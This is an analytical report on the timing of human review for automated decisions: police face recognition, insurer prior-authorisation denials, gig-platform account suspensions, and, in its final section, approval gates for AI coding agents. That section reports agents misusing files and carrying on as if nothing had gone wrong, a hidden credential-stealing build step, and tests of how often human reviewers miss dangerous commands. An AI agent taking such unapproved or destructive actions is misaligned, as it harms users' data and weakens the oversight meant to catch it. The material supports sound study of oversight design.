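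The surest safeguard would have been to look for evidence that didn't depend on Williams's face. The guidelines suggest asking whether the person was somewhere else at the time. Williams had posted a video from his car on his way home from work at about the time of the theft. Police had roughly ten months between the match and the arrest to ask him where he had been.

Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on face recognition, or on a line-up that directly follows a face recognition search. The restriction on line-ups would have stopped this arrest, and European countries could add it to their own laws without waiting for December 2027.

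## Health insurance denials and review before a refusal

In much of American health care, a doctor must ask whether the patient's insurer will pay for a treatment before giving it, a process called prior authorisation. The doctor's office sends the diagnosis and supporting records, and the patient waits while the insurer decides whether to approve the request. After a denial, the doctor can send more records, and the patient can appeal, pay privately or go without the treatment.

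Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that replace traditional Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people. They decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF's later analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), found that the median response time is now about a day and attributed this at least partly to AI and other technology.

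### Why approvals and denials need different review points

If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for one the patient didn't need, so it has a financial reason to look for such errors, and it can do this later by checking a sample of approved requests. A wrong denial means the patient gets the scan late or not at all, but it saves the insurer money, so the insurer has little reason to look for the mistake.

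An automated denial, unlike an automated approval, overrules a doctor who has usually examined the patient. It therefore makes sense to let software approve requests immediately, with sample checks afterwards, and to have a clinician review every denial before the insurer sends it.

Wrong approvals can also harm patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, notes in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. For risky procedures that doctors often overuse, an insurer might reasonably have a clinician check the approvals too.

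### What California requires

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, enacted in September 2024, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) contains the full text.

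Automated approvals are probably legal. One sentence of the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for such a clinician, which could include approvals, but it refers back to a provision that restricts only denials and modifications. Elsewhere, the law implies that other staff will approve requests.

The same sections of California law contain the time limits:

| What the insurer must do | Time limit | When the clock starts |
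|---|---|---|
| Decide an ordinary request | Five business days | When the insurer has the information it reasonably needs and has asked for |
| Decide an urgent request | 72 hours, or less if federal law sets a shorter limit | The same |
| Decide about care the patient has already received | 30 days | The same |
| Tell the doctor the decision on planned or current care | 24 hours | At the decision |
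| Tell the patient in writing about a denial of planned care | Two business days | At the decision |

The weak point of the review window is the event that starts it, because an insurer can delay that event by asking for one more test result. The law limits this by allowing insurers to request only what is reasonably necessary, but a patient may find it hard to judge whether a request for records meets that standard.

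Two other provisions strengthen the review. A denial letter to a doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a clinician who signs hundreds of denials a day is likely to get many calls. If treatment is already under way, it must continue, and the insurer must keep paying for it, until the treating doctor knows of the decision and has agreed on a suitable care plan.

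On 3 August, Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed no health insurance AI bill from the current session as enacted in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York or Virginia. Illinois legislators had passed a ban on automated "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required insurers to report how many denied claims AI had helped to process.

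After examining insurers' data, Massachusetts instead banned prior authorisation for many in-network services, including some that insurers nearly always approved, KFF reports. This may help patients more than a better review would, since requiring approval for services that insurers nearly always approve mostly adds delay.

### Federal deadlines

A 2024 federal rule gives several kinds of health plan 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven calendar days to decide standard ones (CMS, 2024). In 2026 the seven-day limit replaced a 14-day one for Medicare Advantage and for Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes. Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace still have 15 days for standard requests.

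An insurer that obtains an extension has 14 days instead of seven to decide a prior authorization request, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. States can set a shorter limit for urgent requests, but that limit doesn't bind Medicare Advantage plans.

Most answers come much sooner than this, with a median of one day. But the median is a poor guide to how long denials take, because insurers approve more than 80% of requests and software can approve the easy ones in seconds. An insurer could take ten days over every denial and still report a median of one day. Reporting the times to approval and denial separately would fix this.

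### When the deadline arrives and nobody has read the file

Suppose a California insurer receives the last of the information it needs for an urgent request at 9 a.m. on Monday. It must decide within 72 hours, and a clinician must make any denial. If no clinician has opened the file by 8:50 a.m. on Thursday, the insurer has ten minutes left to meet both requirements.

An insurer can't legally let software send a denial. If the deadline is close and no clinician has reviewed the request, the insurer can approve it unread, answer late, or ask a clinician to deny it after a glance. The last option meets the deadline but probably breaks the duty to consider the patient's circumstances.

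If an insurer's decision will be late, it must tell the doctor and patient in writing, give the reason and estimate when it will decide. The law accepts only missing information, the need for an expert reviewer or a further examination as reasons, so a shortage of clinicians doesn't excuse a delay. The state regulator may impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan would be a crime, according to the digest of SB 1120 (California Legislature, 2025). Under these sections, a late request isn't approved automatically, so the patient must still wait for a decision.

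The federal regulations for Medicare Advantage treat an insurer's missed deadline as a denial, which the patient can appeal. A request can therefore count as denied without any clinician having decided to deny it.

California's insurers have an incentive to deny requests after only a brief human review. Approving an expensive operation costs the insurer money and missing the deadline may bring a penalty, while a hasty denial looks like any other unless somebody checks how long the clinician had the file open. Automatically approving requests still undecided at the deadline would remove that incentive, since the insurer would then pay for treatments it hadn't reviewed in time. The main objection is that this would also approve fraudulent requests and treatments that could hurt the patient. A legislature could meet much of that objection by exempting a short list of risky or frequently abused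 procedures and requiring complete records for the rest.

### The WISeR pilot in Medicare

Traditional Medicare has required prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026, CMS extended the requirement in six states through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), due to run until the end of 2031. The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

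Like California's law, WISeR treats approvals and denials differently. CMS wants automated approvals "wherever possible" but requires a human clinician to review every denial. Contractors normally have three days to answer a request, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. A doctor can treat the patient without requesting approval first, in which case the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

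After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and can discuss it with a clinician at the contractor. However, DLA Piper (2026) explains that a formal appeal is available only once the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. If the doctor won't risk not being paid, the patient goes without the treatment and cannot appeal.

Contractors missed the deadline almost from the start. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days. In Arizona, CMS learned in late February that the contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. EFF, which obtained the records by suing CMS, found one request that went unanswered for 83 days.

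Zyter replied that the problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". That may be true, but a careful decision doesn't help the patient while it stays in the contractor's system, much as the cancellation at Kenwood High School didn't help the student. The time limit should therefore run until the contractor sends the answer.

CMS responded by demanding explanations and corrective plans, and it threatened to withhold one company's payments. These steps put pressure on contractors but don't decide any patient's case. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. The state's hospital association ran the survey and a senator critical of the pilot published it, so it may overstate the typical delay.

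About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, had told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. For patients, automatic approval is the right default when nobody is available to review a denial, though Medicare would pay for some treatments it shouldn't.

The contractors still have a financial incentive to deny requests, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves. Jones Day's *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025) notes that several states prohibit similar arrangements when commercial plans make payment decisions. CMS withholds payment for denials that patients overturn on appeal and reduces payments for poor quality scores, but EFF found that this reduction is only 5% to 10%.

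Two of the contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it believed doctors overused them, so a high denial rate alone doesn't show that the reviews were wrong. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports the first study of the pilot. Patients received fewer of the services, but the study couldn't determine whether they had needed the ones they didn't get.

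One analysis suggests that the human reviews matter. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports a Washington Post analysis in which contractors in Texas initially approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review. If those figures are right, people reversed more than half of the initial refusals. But the figures are third-hand, and the human review may have included requests that doctors had resubmitted with better records.

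### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off the denials in batches.

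Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payments to doctors. It also said that nobody lost care because of the system, since it dealt with claims for treatment patients had already received. Reviewing claims after treatment does differ from prior authorisation, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still get the bill. Cigna also didn't explain in its reply how a doctor could judge a claim in about a second.

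Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California later in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

Cigna's process formally counted as review before effect, because a licensed doctor approved each denial before the company issued it. A law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing about this process, except perhaps the number of denials a doctor signed at once.

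SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't expressly require insurers to record how long each review took. The regulator may inspect the software, and if the software logs when a clinician opens and closes a file, those records would at least reveal denials signed as quickly as Cigna's.

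### How many clinicians a 72-hour limit requires

An insurer can meet a deadline by hiring clinicians, letting software approve more requests, or shortening reviews.

Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan with 500,000 members promises to answer every request within 72 hours. At the average of 1.7 requests per member, it receives 850,000 a year, or 3,400 on each of 250 working days. Software approves 80% of them immediately, which leaves 680 a day for clinicians to review. Each clinician spends six hours a day on reviews.

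| Minutes per review | Reviews per clinician per day | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 10 | 36 | 19 |
| 20 | 18 | 38 |

At Cigna's speed, one doctor would finish the day's 680 cases in under 14 minutes. The difference between that and employing 19 full-time clinicians explains much of the temptation to rush reviews. "Experiments on reviewers' time and the order of their judgement" covers what hurried reviewers miss.

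The table's figure of 19 clinicians is the bare minimum, because they can review 684 requests a day and 680 arrive. If four of them are ill for a week, the plan falls 140 cases behind each day and ends the week with a backlog of 700. A request that arrives late on Friday then waits until Tuesday, although its 72 hours run out on Monday evening. Once everyone is back, the team can reduce the backlog by only four cases a day, so clearing it takes 175 working days.

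With 21 clinicians, the same week of illness leaves a backlog of 340, which the full team clears in less than five working days. A regulator that sets a 72-hour limit should therefore ask how many spare clinicians an insurer has, and who works at weekends. "How to choose a review point and a deadline" gives formulas for waiting times.

Automating more approvals also helps. If the software approved 90% of requests instead of 80%, ten clinicians could review the rest at ten minutes each. The insurer would pay for more treatments that a clinician might have refused, but it would save nine salaries, and many patients would get an answer immediately.

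### What denial and appeal rates show

Insurers reverse many of their denials when somebody appeals, according to the two KFF analyses and the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The inspector general's June 2026 report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, examined requests to move patients into skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay.

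| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, standard requests, 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, standard requests, 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| Federal marketplace, largest insurers, standard requests, 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
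| Nursing facility admissions, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures cover different sets of insurers and requests, so they don't show that denials rose.

The four-in-five reversal rate in the first row covers only denials that were appealed, which were 11.5% of all denials in 2024. People who appeal aren't typical, since they probably have stronger cases or doctors willing to do the paperwork, so the rate can't be applied to all denials. The 2024 figures show only that insurers reversed about 9% of all their denials, and about 17% of those for nursing facilities.

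A reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the original review was bad. The first request may have lacked a document that the patient's doctor supplied on appeal, so the reviewing clinician may have been right to refuse it. The reversal rate also depends on how the appeal works. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the plan to review the case more carefully on appeal. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic step, so their lower reversal rates could mean that fewer of their denials were wrong or that their appeals corrected fewer of the wrong ones.

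The nursing facility figures are still hard to dismiss. naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, processed half the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. If the reversals were mainly due to missing records, calling to request them before the denial would have been quicker for everyone. HHS OIG concluded that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and it was concerned about patients who never appealed.

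HHS OIG (2022) had doctors examine a set of prior authorisation denials by Medicare Advantage plans, whether or not the patient had appealed. The doctors found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the rate was the same in 2024, plans wrongly denied about 530,000 of the 4.1 million requests they refused in full or in part that year.

None of these figures shows how many denials began with a software recommendation or how long clinicians spent reviewing them. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied with AI and other technology. A regulator could learn more by repeating the 2022 check each year on a random sample of denials and comparing the error rate with the logged review times. If the errors were concentrated among the shortest reviews, the regulator would have grounds for setting a minimum review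 time or a daily limit on reviews.

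## Suspended platform accounts and review within two weeks

When a company such as Uber, Bolt or Deliveroo suspends a driver's or courier's account, that person can't take jobs through its app. Unlike an insurer's denial, which withholds a treatment the patient hasn't had yet, a suspension takes away income the worker was already earning, so the harm starts before they can complain. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million.

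### How software suspends a driver

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software in Europe to track drivers' behavior and customer ratings. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, two patterns counted as suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. If the software detected either, it could temporarily block the driver's account. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

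A suspended driver loses income from the first hour. If the suspension starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the driver misses that evening's fares, and restoring the account on Monday doesn't recover them. The driver still has to make car and insurance payments. A driver who already works for a second app can switch to it, but others may have to wait for a new company to approve them.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros for making these decisions automatically and not telling drivers enough about them. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber had since stopped the practice.

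Uber is appealing the decision. It told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that in 2021 only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and the regulator hasn't published a total. Even a brief suspension can cost a driver several days' income. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, objected mainly to the timing of human review: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

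### What the Platform Work Directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human decision before a platform suspends an account and a review afterwards on request. The four steps in the table come from Articles 10 and 11.

| Step | Deadline | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human being takes the decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account | Before the suspension, since software may not decide it | How much the person must check |
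| The platform gives the worker written reasons | The day the decision takes effect, at the latest | Whether the worker can respond before losing the account |
| The platform answers a request for review in writing | Two weeks after it receives the request | Whether the account stays blocked in the meantime |
| The platform corrects a decision that infringed the worker's rights | Two weeks after it adopted the decision | What happens if it misses the deadline |

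The first rule apparently prevents a platform from letting software block an account for even a few hours while an employee looks into the case. Article 10 has no exception for emergencies, and the preamble defines restricting an account as any limitation on the person's ability to work through it.

The two-week deadline for answering a review request starts when the worker makes the request, but the two-week deadline for correcting a wrongful decision starts when the platform makes the decision. Suppose a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to answer, but it should have corrected a wrongful decision by 15 March. Taken literally, the duty to correct doesn't depend on a complaint, so platforms would have to find their own mistakes within two weeks. That would protect workers well, but it is hard to enforce, because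 an outsider would rarely learn about a mistake unless the worker complained.

The correction deadline also applies only when the decision infringed the worker's rights. The preamble mentions labour rights, protection from discrimination and data protection. A suspension based on false information about a driver may well infringe data protection rights, but a platform could argue that an honest misjudgement of ambiguous facts does not infringe any of the worker's rights.

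A platform that does not answer within two weeks has broken the law, but the account stays suspended. Countries may give workers more protection than the directive does, so a national law could restore the account automatically at the deadline, except in cases involving passengers' safety.

The directive is stronger on the reviewers' authority. Employees who oversee automated decisions must be able to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or punish employees for doing so. Workers must also be able to discuss the decision with a trained contact person. But Article 11 doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who ordered the suspension.

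Some self-employed workers can't use the two-week review. Article 11 excludes people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on complaints. Article 10 doesn't exclude them, so a human must still decide on their suspensions.

### Countries that met the deadline

Only four EU member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans by then (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*).

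The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country passes its own law. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft when Simet and Bacciarelli wrote on 1 December. A courier suspended in Berlin that week had to rely on the GDPR and existing German law.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss the deadline, but usually does so years later, too late to help someone who needs this week's income.

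### The GDPR and symbolic reviews

The GDPR already applies in every member state. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions, except those that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

Article 22 sets no deadline for that intervention. Article 12 gives a company one month from receiving a request to report what it has done, with two more months if the request is complex. Neither article pauses the decision while the person waits. The directive's two-week deadline would halve the normal wait. The directive also requires a human to decide on the suspension, whatever contract the worker has signed.

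A company can also argue that Article 22 doesn't cover its decision because an employee took part. Uber tried this argument at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The drivers had received notices that their accounts were closed for fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the cases, reports that there had been no personal contact. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had described the decisions as final, with no possibility of reactivation.

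The court ruled for the drivers in April 2023. It found that Uber's reviewers had performed only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court also ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

On the same day, the court ruled on a case against Ola, another ride company. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers had asked about their "fraud probability scores", their earning profiles and how the company allocated journeys. The court treated calculating such scores as automated decision-making too. A score can affect a driver before any suspension, for example if the company gives better jobs to drivers with lower scores. Even a careful review at suspension would come too late to prevent that.

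The two rulings interpreted the GDPR, so they don't settle what the directive means by a decision "taken by a human being". But a court that found Uber's reviews symbolic is unlikely to accept an employee who approves every suspension the software proposes. The Dutch regulator similarly argued in draft guidance from 2025 that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case requires it. A platform could more easily show that its reviewers meet this standard if it recorded what they looked at, whether they contacted the driver, and how often they rejected the software's proposal.

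The GDPR's protection may weaken. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions for automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land notes that the Uber case would have looked different under that text. If the change became law, platform workers would depend more heavily on Article 10 of the directive, and therefore on their governments passing it into national law.

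### What two weeks cost a driver

Suppose a driver earns 100 euros every day, including weekends. On the morning of 1 March, the platform wrongly suspends the driver's account over detours. The driver asks for a review on 4 March, after three days of trying to reach someone by phone. The table shows how much the driver loses if the platform restores the account on the last day each deadline allows.

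| Deadline | Last day | Income lost |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: correct a wrongful decision | 15 March | 1,400 euros |
| Directive: answer the request | 18 March | 1,700 euros |
| GDPR: respond to the request | 4 April | 3,400 euros |
| GDPR: respond, with the full extension | 4 June | 9,500 euros |

For a driver with little savings, 1,400 euros could be the month's rent. The platform loses much less because other drivers can take most of the trips, so it has little financial reason to finish the review early.

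The driver may also have to pursue a claim for lost income after getting the account back. The directive requires the platform to offer compensation when it can't correct a decision, and it gives workers a general right to compensation for infringements of their rights under it. But it doesn't expressly require the platform to pay for income lost during the suspension if it restores the account.

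If an employee reviewed the case before the suspension, an innocent driver would lose nothing, even if the review took two days. The driver could also explain what the software got wrong, for example that a bridge was closed or that the passenger had asked to stop at a pharmacy. Written reasons that arrive on the day of the suspension come too late for the driver to explain this beforehand.

When the suspicion is correct, waiting costs passengers money. If a driver adds 5 euros to each of ten trips a day, two more days of work cost passengers 100 euros. The platform handles the payments, so it can refund the passengers and deduct the money from the driver's next payout. The passengers' loss is much smaller and easier to reverse than two weeks without income.

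### When to suspend before a full review

Danger to passengers is a good reason to suspend a driver before investigating. If a passenger reports that a driver assaulted them or was drunk, the platform shouldn't leave the account open for two days. The directive allows a quick suspension, since a person on duty can read the report and block the account within minutes. The fuller review, including the driver's version of events, would follow within a day or two.

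This requires someone to be on duty whenever the app is operating, including overnight. A small platform might prefer an automatic block that expires after an hour unless an employee confirms it, which seems a reasonable compromise for reports of violence. But Article 10 probably doesn't allow that, and national governments can't reduce the directive's protection, so the EU would have to amend the directive to allow it.

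Doubts about who is driving can be urgent as well. The directive's preamble describes people who rent their accounts to others, including minors. A failed identity check gives the platform reason to stop the driver's next trip, but bad lighting or a new beard could also cause the failure. An employee can compare the two photographs in a few minutes.

Suspected fraud rarely needs the same speed, because the platform can usually hold the disputed fare and leave the account open. It would still have to give written reasons if it refused to pay for work the driver had done. Suspending first makes more sense if someone has taken over a driver's account and is about to withdraw the money, because the platform may not get it back.

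Low ratings are the weakest reason for suspending an account before human review. An average rating falls over many trips, so a platform that has tolerated a low one for weeks can wait two more days for a reviewer. If one of those ratings came with a report of dangerous driving, the platform should deal with that report when it arrives, whatever the average rating is.

Platforms could also pay suspended drivers their average earnings until the review ends. This would give the platform a reason to finish quickly, and an innocent driver could afford to wait. Some dishonest drivers would also be paid, so the platform would need a right to recover the money after a finding of fraud. It might not recover much from someone who has left the country, but the amount at risk would be small if the review took two days.

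### Workers who never ask

Review on request reaches only the workers who complain, and some suspended drivers won't know they can ask for it. In a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them. Others may struggle to write a complaint in the local language, or may find other work before the answer arrives.

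The directive removes some of these obstacles. A union or other representative can request the review for the worker where national law allows it, and the platform may not punish anyone for complaining. The written reasons should also help, especially if a country requires them to include a link for requesting a review.

It is unclear what share of suspended workers ask for a review, or how many of those get their accounts back. The closest figures come from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli describe. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about one in seven of all workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

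These are workers' own reports from one American state, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey also doesn't show how long the workers waited. But if anything like half of deactivations are mistaken, a platform can't justify deactivating workers on a software flag alone. The true share of mistakes could even be higher, since workers who never asked for a review had little chance of being cleared. As with insurance appeals, a high success rate among complaints wouldn't show how many mistakes went uncorrected.

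The argument for relying on requests is that they direct reviewers to disputed cases. A driver who knows the accusation is true has less reason to complain, so an hour spent reviewing complaints may correct more mistakes than an hour spent on suspensions picked at random. Complaints can also change a system for everyone. The case against Uber began with a collective complaint from 171 French drivers, which reached the French regulator in 2020. The fine came six years later, too late to help a driver who needed the account back that month.

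The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. A platform could use that evaluation to re-examine a random sample of suspensions that nobody contested. If 10% of them were wrong, it could estimate how many wrongful suspensions had gone uncontested, and contact the affected drivers in the sample to restore their accounts. Two years is a long time to leave them suspended, so a smaller weekly sample would be better.

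## AI systems that take actions, and approval before execution

A reviewer can check all of a police report or a denial letter before anyone acts on it, because it is a single output. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, takes a series of actions, and each can depend on the one before. It might search some files, run a command, change a database and email a customer. If the agent picks the wrong file at the start, every later step can look correct and still do damage.

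A review of the finished work would come too late for some of an agent's steps. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) treat the intermediate steps as behaviour to govern, along with the final output. They propose checkpoints where the agent pauses until a person gives permission or clarifies the task.

Some steps also leave no trace in the finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without changing the code the agent delivers. Even a request for approval may not reveal the effect. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026), an ordinary-looking command builds a program that includes a malicious component, which reads the user's login key during the build. The person approving the command can't see this from its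 wording.

### California's SB 833

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. It covered AI systems that state agencies use to run or control access to critical infrastructure, such as dams, transport and emergency services. It did not cover private companies.

The amended bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) would have required a person to monitor the system in real time, and to review and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. If prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency would instead have reviewed the system's actions periodically.

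Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee to run its human oversight, and these employees would also have decided whether approvals were disruptive enough for the exception to apply. An agency that bought a system to work faster would have had a reason to find them disruptive. The employees would have had to send the state's Department of Technology a summary of an annual assessment, but nobody outside the agency would have needed to agree to the exception.

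The bill set no interval for the periodic reviews, so an agency could have argued that once a year was enough. The annual assessment didn't fill this gap, because it covered the system's overall performance and risks rather than particular actions.

The exception would also have covered some of the fastest and most dangerous actions, because it depended on how much waiting for approval would disrupt the system, not on how much harm a mistake could do. California's transport department has tested traffic signals that adjust to live traffic. Nobody could approve every change of the lights, and a bad change mostly just delays drivers by a few minutes. If software opened the gates of a state dam within seconds of a flood surge, waiting for approval would disrupt that system too, but a mistake could drown people downstream.

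As written, the exception also seems to apply to a whole system, so the agency could have stopped approving the dam software's slower decisions too, such as next month's maintenance plan.

An earlier version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 833* reproduces, had a narrower exception. It applied only to existing systems critical to state infrastructure, and only if oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". But it removed both the monitoring and approval requirements for those systems without replacing either. The later version kept the monitoring requirement but didn't expressly require that the person monitoring the system be able to stop it.

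A better exception would let people approve limits in advance. The dam software could make small gate movements without individual approval, and staff could review them every week. Larger movements would each need approval, except under an emergency procedure that engineers had already approved. Staff would review each use of that procedure the same day.

The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 on 3 June 2025. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15 to 0 in July, after McNerney agreed to remove an incident reporting system that industry groups opposed. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which ended its progress. The bill's history does not include a reason. An analysis for that committee had estimated that the bill's costs to state agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year.

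### When agents ask for approval

The best evidence on approval requests comes from agents that write software, especially Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex.

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and asks the user for approval before an action that would cross a fixed boundary. OpenAI's documentation gives leaving the sandbox and using the network as examples. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Approval for the session saves time, but the user then approves later actions of that type without seeing them.

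Other rules depend on whether anyone can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that approval requests should show whether an action is recoverable, and that irreversible actions could need extra confirmation. Asking only about irreversible actions would interrupt people much less often than asking about every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls from limited information.

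An agent can also stop when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

This helps with unclear instructions, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

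Users seem to want agents to pause for more than one reason. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed code that was critical, security-sensitive or in production (the live system that customers or staff depend on), and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

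The share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop is a more useful measure of their care than their approval rate. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless.

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. "Experiments on reviewers' time and the order of their judgement" covers reviewer fatigue.

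Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the human reviewers would have blocked only six more, raising the total from 937 to 943. The gap between the automated check and the reviewers is very large, even though the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about past incidents didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The figures are self-reported and come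 from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny. Diffs may give developers something concrete to check, or careful developers may be more likely to inspect them.

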